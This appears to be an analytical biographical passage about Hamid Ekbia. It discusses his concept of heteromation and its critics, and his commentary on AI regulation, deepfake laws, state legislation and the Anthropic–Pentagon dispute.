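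Work can be exploitative even if people enjoy it, just as a musician can love playing and still get a bad contract. But a free service is a real return for that work and should be counted. The charge of exploitation is strongest where people need the income, have few other options and have no say over the terms, as is the case for many microworkers. It is weak for someone who writes an occasional restaurant review and uses the site to choose where to eat.

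O'Hara also objects that the concept covers too much. The book counts the effort of preparing a room for a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as heteromated labor. He replies that people also tidy up before a human cleaner arrives, and nobody thinks the cleaner is exploiting them. Other writers' concepts of digital labor have the same problem. *Cannibal Machine*, a review in La Vie des idées of a book by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reports that he counts even liking an article on Facebook as work. In *Mission Impossible?*, a review of Kylie Jarrett's *Digital Labor*, Goodwin doubts that the extended concept describes anything distinct from general changes in work under capitalism.

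Irani considers the concept's breadth a strength because it led Ekbia and Nardi to cases that studies of digital labor had neglected, such as the Brazilian kiosks. She is right that it helps find such cases, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about them. A minimum wage could help a microworker but not a Roomba owner, who doesn't need help. The concept is better for finding hidden labor than for proving that everyone it covers suffers the same injustice.

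Irani also questions whether people take part mainly for emotional satisfaction. She cites Lisa Nakamura's research on Black women who help moderate Twitter without pay by reporting harassment. They do it because people are abusing them. Irani faults the book for ignoring such feminist and antiracist scholarship, which traces the habit of treating some people's work as free back to slavery and colonialism. That history also counts against calling heteromation entirely new. Irani sees it as one example of a wider process, and compares it to the trade in wild mushrooms, in which merchants profit from forests and hobbyists that they do nothing to sustain.

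The theory behind the argument is more doubtful than the cases. Ekbia and Nardi write that heteromation seems to verify Marx's labor theory of value, which holds that the value of goods comes from the labor needed to produce them. The profits of social media companies don't verify it, because economists who reject Marx would also expect a company to earn a lot if it gets content for free and sells advertising beside it. Testing the theory would require finding out whether value follows the amount of labor, which can't be determined from examples of profitable companies.

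The book's remedies include a universal basic income and taking food, care and housing out of the market. O'Hara finds no route from the present to that future. Irani wants more attention to movements already fighting for democratic control of technology, and objects that the book dismisses indigenous resistance as "doomed". Blunden (2017) endorses the analysis and calls heteromation a new stage of capitalist exploitation, but recommends the book as "a good opening to a discussion" about what to do.

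In *Keynes's Grandchildren and Marx's Gig Workers*, Ekbia and Nardi (2019) later defended their central claim that human labor still matters. The title alludes to John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay predicting that his generation's grandchildren might work only fifteen hours a week. Ekbia and Nardi place today's fear that machines will make people superfluous within that older debate about technology and work, which they argue overlooks hidden forms of labor that create value. Their argument answers predictions of a world without work better than it answers O'Hara, who complained that they call too many things labor.

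### Human labor behind AI models

In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) extend the concept to AI companies and use it to challenge the image of AI as self-sufficient. They argue that AI systems rely on networks of low-paid people, often in precarious conditions, who label data, moderate content and check facts. People also judge the quality of models' answers, and developers use those judgments in training. A company can therefore sell a product as automatic although many people helped to make it work.

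Companies also train language models on text that people wrote for other purposes, including forum posts and reviews. This weakens the argument that free use of a website is a fair return for what its users contribute. Someone who answered questions on a forum in 2012 may have accepted free use of the site in exchange, but could hardly have agreed to help train a commercial product that now answers the same questions.

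Models have taken over some of the tasks in Ekbia and Nardi's examples. Software can read the distorted words that web users once transcribed for Google. Language models sort, summarize and translate text, all typical microtasks, for a small fraction of what human workers cost. If companies use people where software would be too expensive, as Ekbia argues, cheaper and better software should turn heteromated tasks into automated ones. Human work won't necessarily disappear, because companies also need people for new tasks that models still do badly. A model's ability to do a task also doesn't show how many workers have lost that work.

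In 2017 Nardi and Ekbia called the debate over AI and jobs "a false battle between AI and people", arguing that the real issue was the terms on which people worked. That was reasonable then, but it is too dismissive now that AI can complete long software projects and much of the routine work that microworkers did. It matters how much work will remain for people as well as what they earn for it. Ekbia and Nardi came closer to addressing both questions a year later, when they described Uber drivers who supply their own cars, bear the risks and get no health insurance or paid vacation. They noted that the company planned to replace these drivers with automated vehicles, so heteromation can be a stage on the way to automation.

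Pasquinelli writes in *Vectors for Workers* (2026) that a theory of automation should explain how automation develops and why it takes one form rather than another. Heteromation partly meets this standard, because the relative cost of people and software helps to explain which tasks companies leave to people. It explains less about which tasks engineers will learn to automate next.

### Data and universal access

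*Big Data Is Not a Monolith* (2016), a collection that Ekbia edited with Cassidy Sugimoto and Michael Mattioli, presents the views of scientists, philosophers, policymakers and managers on what "big data" means. Its contributors come from technology, law, media and the study of organizations. As the title suggests, the book claims that large-scale data is not one thing with one set of effects. Ekbia and Nardi's 2018 article shows why this matters for political economy. Algorithms that search for similarities can help find new uses for existing drugs. Dating sites apply much the same method to people, but Ekbia and Nardi doubt that it works as well there, because standard profiles make people easy to compare but hide what is unique about them. The article also describes a cycle in which companies collect data about people, look for patterns, sort people into categories and use the categories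 to influence their behavior. Who gains from data therefore depends on who runs this cycle and for what purpose.

*Universal Access and Its Asymmetries* (2022), written with Harmeet Sawhney, is about who should get services such as the telephone or the internet, and who should pay for them. The usual analysis weighs the costs to the system of connecting everyone against the benefits to the people connected. Ekbia and Sawhney add the costs to individuals and the benefits to the system. Those benefits to the system are relevant to heteromation, because a network that profits from its users' unpaid contributions gains from each new user. Ekbia and Nardi cite a plan announced in 2013 by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to bring internet access to five billion people as an example of capital's drive to grow. Such a plan could greatly help people without a connection and still make its sponsor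 richer, and an assessment of it should include both effects.

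## Views on AI risk and regulation since 2023

Since moving to Syracuse, Ekbia has set out his views on AI policy mainly in press comments, interviews, newsletters and testimony to a state legislature. *Heteromation* asked who profits from a technology and who loses from it, and he often asks the same about the rules for AI. Most of these statements are a few sentences long, so they show his positions more clearly than his reasons.

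### Risk

Public alarm about AI grew in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, asked AI labs to pause their "giant AI experiments". Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

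In a comment to Bloomberg Law, probably from that summer, Ekbia blamed academics as well as "Silicon Valley folks" for spreading fear and anxiety. He asked people to "take a deep breath" and see what risks and promises were really possible. In the quotation, which appears in a list of older news on the Maxwell School event page *Rumman Chowdhury* (2024), he does not specify which fears he meant. Considering both risks and promises is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should get, because a small chance of an enormous loss can matter more than a likely but modest gain.

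At a meeting in July 2023, Ekbia told Carme Artigas Brugal, Spain's secretary of state for digitalization and AI, that brain implants have great medical potential but could threaten human autonomy. Maxwell School's *ASPI Director Hamid Ekbia Visits Spain to Discuss Challenges in Regulating AI* (2023) reports that he praised Spain's approach to such issues. The country's Charter of Digital Rights starts from fundamental rights such as human dignity, so regulators can apply it to devices invented after it was written.

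On the business channel FINTECH.TV in December 2024, Ekbia disagreed with people who liken AI to the atomic bomb. He said AI has risks, but not "that kind of risk", according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Discusses the Transformative Future of AI on FINTECH.TV* (2024). He described the concerns as ethical, economic, social and cultural, and said society had to address them "before it is too late", with policy as one of its best tools.

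Ekbia has made no known public statement on whether AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. His remark about the bomb doesn't establish his view, because he did not explain which features of the bomb he had in mind, and the lack of a statement is not evidence either way. The subject became far more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Millions of people then learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

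In the same FINTECH.TV interview, Ekbia predicted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would dominate AI "for a while, but not necessarily in the long run". The forecast fits the history in *Artificial Dreams*, where one approach after another rises and fades. Deep learning still dominates two years later, as he expected, but he gave no date for its decline, so nothing since then could be evidence against the second half of his forecast.

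He also said that AI is here to stay and is in that sense indispensable, but that its "trajectory is not inevitable". People can therefore accept the technology and still argue over whom it should serve. He says it should serve the majority of society "rather than just a select few".

### Laws in Washington, Europe and the states

In the fall of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine forums where senators heard from people with an interest in AI. Schumer promoted the diversity of the speakers. After the second forum, in October, Ekbia told The Messenger that all the groups had been present "but the balance is heavily tilted toward industry", as the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Senate's AI Summit in The Messenger Article* (2023) reports.

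Other evidence from the period supports his doubt, though none of it concerns that meeting. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* found only two civil society groups and one labor union among the 21 participants in the forum on national security, and described it as perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a separate set of Senate hearings, held in 2023 and 2024, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Attendance is only a rough measure of influence, since senators can discount what a company tells them, but it affects which problems they hear about.

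Ekbia expected the same imbalance to affect the American response to the European Union's AI Act. When the European Parliament passed the act in March 2024, he said it was "certain to put pressure on other countries", especially the United States, to write their own rules. He also said big companies would press Congress to "compensate" for the European limits in the name of innovation. The Academic Alliance for AI Policy, which he directs, published the comment on its website.

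The second prediction has held up better than the first. Congress considered barring states for ten years from regulating AI, without putting comparable federal rules in place. The Senate removed the provision 99 to 1, and Congress later declined to include a similar measure in a defense bill. President Trump then issued an executive order with the same aim, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Ekbia correctly predicted a push for less regulation, but the Senate vote shows that Congress does not always support it.

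His most direct attempt to influence a law was in Massachusetts. In *AAAIP Gives Testimony in Strong Support of Massachusetts Bill*, Ekbia (2024) announced on May 10 that he had traveled to the state that week to testify for bill S.2730 on the alliance's behalf. The legislature had scheduled a hearing on the bill for May 7. He described the bill as a ban on deceptive synthetic media that depict a candidate or party within 90 days of an election in which they are on the ballot.

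The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2730* is less strict than that. If, a month before the vote, someone posted a realistic fake video of a candidate accepting a bribe, and knew or should have known that it was a deceptive deepfake, the candidate could sue for up to $10,000 and ask a court to stop its distribution. The video would be legal if it carried a statement, on screen throughout, that AI had generated or manipulated it. The bill also exempts satire and parody, and it protects news broadcasters that make clear the video may not be authentic.

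The label requirement is a reasonable compromise, because people can still speak and viewers know what they are watching. The penalty is less convincing, because a campaign might consider $10,000 a small price for a damaging video, and a court order could come too late to undo the harm.

Laws of this kind face a free-speech objection. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposed two later Massachusetts bills and pointed out that in August 2025 a court struck down California's ban on deceptive election media for violating the First Amendment. The objection is weaker against S.2730 than against an outright ban, because a speaker can comply by adding a label. But the label must be at least as large as any other text in the video, which could interfere with the message.

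S.2730 did not pass in the form Ekbia supported. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes in election communications* (2024) records that a new draft, S.2831, replaced it that June. The state's House of Representatives later passed two bills on AI in elections, by 154 votes to 3 and 157 to 0, and sent them to the Senate. According to Kate Lipper-Garabedian's *State Representative Lipper-Garabedian Joins Massachusetts House to Pass Bills Regulating AI Use*, one of them keeps the idea of labeling and would require political advertisements to disclose AI-generated material, with a fine of up to $1,000.

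By the fall of 2025 Ekbia had come to see state laws as the "next best option" in the absence of federal ones. On October 1, after California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for AI companies, he called it "perhaps the best that we could hope for" in an anti-regulatory climate. Munoz (2025), in *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, quotes him approving of the requirements that companies publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. He complained that the law relies on the conscience of individual whistleblowers instead of holding companies liable for failures. He expected other states to follow with narrower laws, for example on AI companions and therapists for children and teenagers.

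Some investors and companies object that fifty states could produce conflicting rules. Ekbia dismissed this as "nothing but a distraction" and an attempt to suppress legislation. His dismissal is too sweeping, because a small company that sells across the country would face real costs from conflicting laws. A fairer test of the objectors' sincerity is whether they would accept an equally strong federal law.

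In February 2026 Ekbia told CNN that election-related activity by companies like OpenAI and the data company Palantir could be understood as "preemptive measures" against the possible results of the election. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and other technology figures had launched Leading the Future, a group that pledged more than $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates. The Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026) also mentions a rival group, Public First, which backs candidates who favor responsible AI policies.

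### Regulation and innovation

Ekbia gave his fullest account of how government shapes AI on January 23, 2025, just after Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI development. He argued that the federal government has a decisive role whether or not it regulates. When it seemed willing to regulate, he said, companies were interested in its guidance because common rules would put them on an equal footing. Without such rules, he said, control passes to a few big corporations "who have shown the ineffectiveness of self-regulation again and again".

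Ekbia had been blunter in the Academic Alliance for AI Policy's *December Newsletter*, written after the 2024 election. He said the election was "guaranteed" to lead to less safe AI if the new administration carried out its plan to roll back existing rules. No one could have guaranteed that, since companies may keep safety measures for other reasons, such as their reputation or fear of lawsuits.

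His main example in January was Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, endorsed AI regulation before senators in September 2023, but the company changed Facebook's fact-checking policy as the new administration prepared to take office. Syracuse University's *AI Policy Expert Discusses Changing Regulatory Landscape* quotes Ekbia's prediction that this was "just the beginning of a decline in transparency and accountability". The example shows how quickly a voluntary policy can change when political conditions do. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because fact-checking posts is a different task from making an AI system safe.

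Ekbia also called it a myth that less regulation leads to more innovation. He argued that dominant companies often suppress innovation by buying patents from smaller firms and leaving them unused. He cited Google's purchase of Motorola Mobility in 2012, which he said Google made "just to shelve" many of Motorola's 17,000 patents. When it announced the deal, however, Google said the patents would help protect its Android phone software against rivals.

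Even if Ekbia is right about Motorola, the example supports stronger competition and patent law more than it supports rules for AI. American companies have since made very rapid progress in AI with little federal regulation, which counts against the idea that innovation depends on regulation. This doesn't show that safety rules would have slowed them down much. Whether they would have is the more important question for a lawmaker, and the story of Google's patents doesn't help answer it.

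Ekbia expected companies to comply separately with European and American requirements, which would leave Americans with less safety and privacy, and perhaps higher prices. In 2024, Meta confirmed that it trains AI models on Facebook and Instagram users' posts, which is another case of heteromation. Ekbia told Cybernews that attempts to regulate this use of people's data had met powerful opposition across the United States.

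### Anthropic, the Pentagon and self-regulation

Ekbia opposes self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own limits in place of law. His most developed argument against it concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which presents itself as safety-minded. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

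In late February 2026 Trump announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a type of designation the government had previously used only for Chinese and Russian firms. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) says he also appeared to threaten to bar the Pentagon's suppliers from doing any business with the company.

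Ekbia responded on March 13, first saying that most public funding for AI in the United States comes from defense, so companies "either have to budge or shut themselves out from this unique source". But AI companies also raise money from investors and sell to businesses and consumers, so one with enough private income could give up a defense contract. The government's power over Anthropic went well beyond the funding that Ekbia emphasized. Hegseth's threat against suppliers was more dangerous than losing a contract, because Anthropic depends on Amazon for cloud storage and on Nvidia for chips.

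The next premise is that companies that show restraint lose out to competitors. Ekbia described the industry's "moral economy" as that of the jungle, in which companies expect rewards only for "the most reckless, ruthless, and aggressive behaviors". He added that the Trump administration's opposition to regulation pushes them further this way. OpenAI quickly signed a contract with the Pentagon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which supports his view that rivals will take business that a more cautious company turns down.

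But some customers evidently reward restraint, or at least punish companies that appear to lack it. Downloads of Claude rose, and OpenAI faced a backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and sought to amend it.

Ekbia concluded from these premises that society can't count on AI companies to police themselves, "despite even the best intentions". Munoz (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reveals Limits of AI Self-Regulation, Expert Says*, also quotes him welcoming the best counterexample to this conclusion, Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. He said that the company had adjusted some of its safety policies but that its refusal was "cause for celebration", though he wondered whether it would last. He gave some of the credit to employees, who had been vocal during the negotiations. He warned that their influence could shrink if white-collar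 jobs became scarce and workers grew more afraid to object.

The refusal shows that an AI company can restrain itself, but it doesn't disprove Ekbia's conclusion that the public can't rely on AI companies to do so. Disproving it would require every leading company to keep its limits for years, under different managers and financial conditions. One firm's refusal protects people very little if the Pentagon can buy a similar system from a competitor on looser terms.

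Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that limits on how customers may use a product are common, as Chatham House points out, and that a buyer who dislikes them can go elsewhere. In this dispute, the company wanted limits and the government wanted to remove them, so handing the decision to the same administration would have weakened the protection against surveillance. Ekbia's conclusion therefore supports laws that bind the government as well as the industry, passed by a legislature and enforced by courts, rather than giving officials more discretion over AI companies.

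Chatham House reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the market rewards recklessness. It objects that contract negotiators, not legislatures or international bodies, were deciding whether AI could kill without human oversight. Binding international treaties cover nuclear technology, aviation and research on pathogens, but AI has no equivalent. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may therefore help in thinking about regulation, even if Ekbia is right to reject the comparison as a description of the risk.

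These accounts date from the first weeks after the break. By March 4 the contract was ending, though the US military had reportedly still used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran. The dispute was continuing when Ekbia commented on March 13, and he declined to make a firm prediction. He said the outcome would depend on whether competitors served the Pentagon, how hard the administration pushed and whether Anthropic could support itself without defense money.

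Ekbia went further, saying the case showed that it was an "illusion" to think profit and doing good can coexist, an idea he associated with "effective altruism" in Silicon Valley. The term usually means something different: using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, often through donations. The dispute also doesn't show that profit and doing good are incompatible. Anthropic lost a large customer but gained users, and it was still unclear whether the company could sustain its principles financially.

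### The four logics and "Let Us Calculate"

Ekbia's policy comments deal with current companies and governments, but he has also been working on a longer explanation of why AI exists. In *Let us Calculate*, a guest lecture at the University of Bergen in Norway, he traces AI to four "logics", or ways of thinking, that grew out of four modern projects. The title echoes the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who hoped that people would one day settle disagreements by calculating. The lecture's abstract names the logics but gives no detailed cases, so the examples below are not Ekbia's own.

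| Logic | Project behind it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Rationalism | A court uses a numerical score to judge whether a defendant will reoffend |
| Valuation | Capitalism | A company puts a price of two cents on labeling a picture |
| Domination | Colonialism | British officials in India took fingerprints to identify and control people, much as some governments now use face recognition |
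| Delegation | Postmodernism | A bank lets a program decide who gets a loan |

The lecture focuses on calculation. Ekbia argues that rationalism made AI thinkable but pushed reason aside in favor of "a narrow instrumental rationality", the pursuit of efficient ways to reach a goal without considering whether the goal is good. For example, a court's risk-scoring program might predict reoffending accurately, but the prediction wouldn't settle whether it is just to hold people in jail for crimes they may never commit.

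The history of calculating machines is a difficulty for this account. Daston (2018), reviewing a book on the subject by the historian Matthew L. Jones, reports his conclusion that these machines did not immediately suggest the idea of artificial intelligence. Once a machine could do arithmetic, people stopped counting it as intelligence, so the spread of calculation could make a thinking machine seem less plausible.

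Ekbia could reply that he is describing the "conditions of possibility" for AI, and a condition can be necessary without leading straight to the result. The reply works, but Ekbia also asks "why now?", and centuries-old ways of thinking can't explain the timing without more recent causes, such as faster chips and the huge quantity of text on the internet. Nor do they explain why neural networks succeeded where other designs did not. Pasquinelli finds a similar limit in theories that explain automation through economic value, which usually explain little about how engineers design the machines. The four logics are more useful for asking why people want AI to make certain decisions than for explaining how it became able to make them.

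They also have to fit with Ekbia's claim that AI's path is not inevitable. If forces as old and powerful as capitalism and colonialism produced AI, a law on deepfakes or safety reports may seem too small to change its course. Ekbia allows for change by asking what "alternative logics" could counter the existing ones, but the abstract leaves that question to discussion with the audience.

A fuller answer may come in his book *Let Us Calculate: Humanity and the Project of AI*. The available biographies of Ekbia still list it as forthcoming from Columbia University Press, and there is no sign that it had been published by early December 2026. The lecture's subtitle was "Humanity and the Specter of AI", so Ekbia has changed at least the subtitle, and the book may develop the four logics differently.
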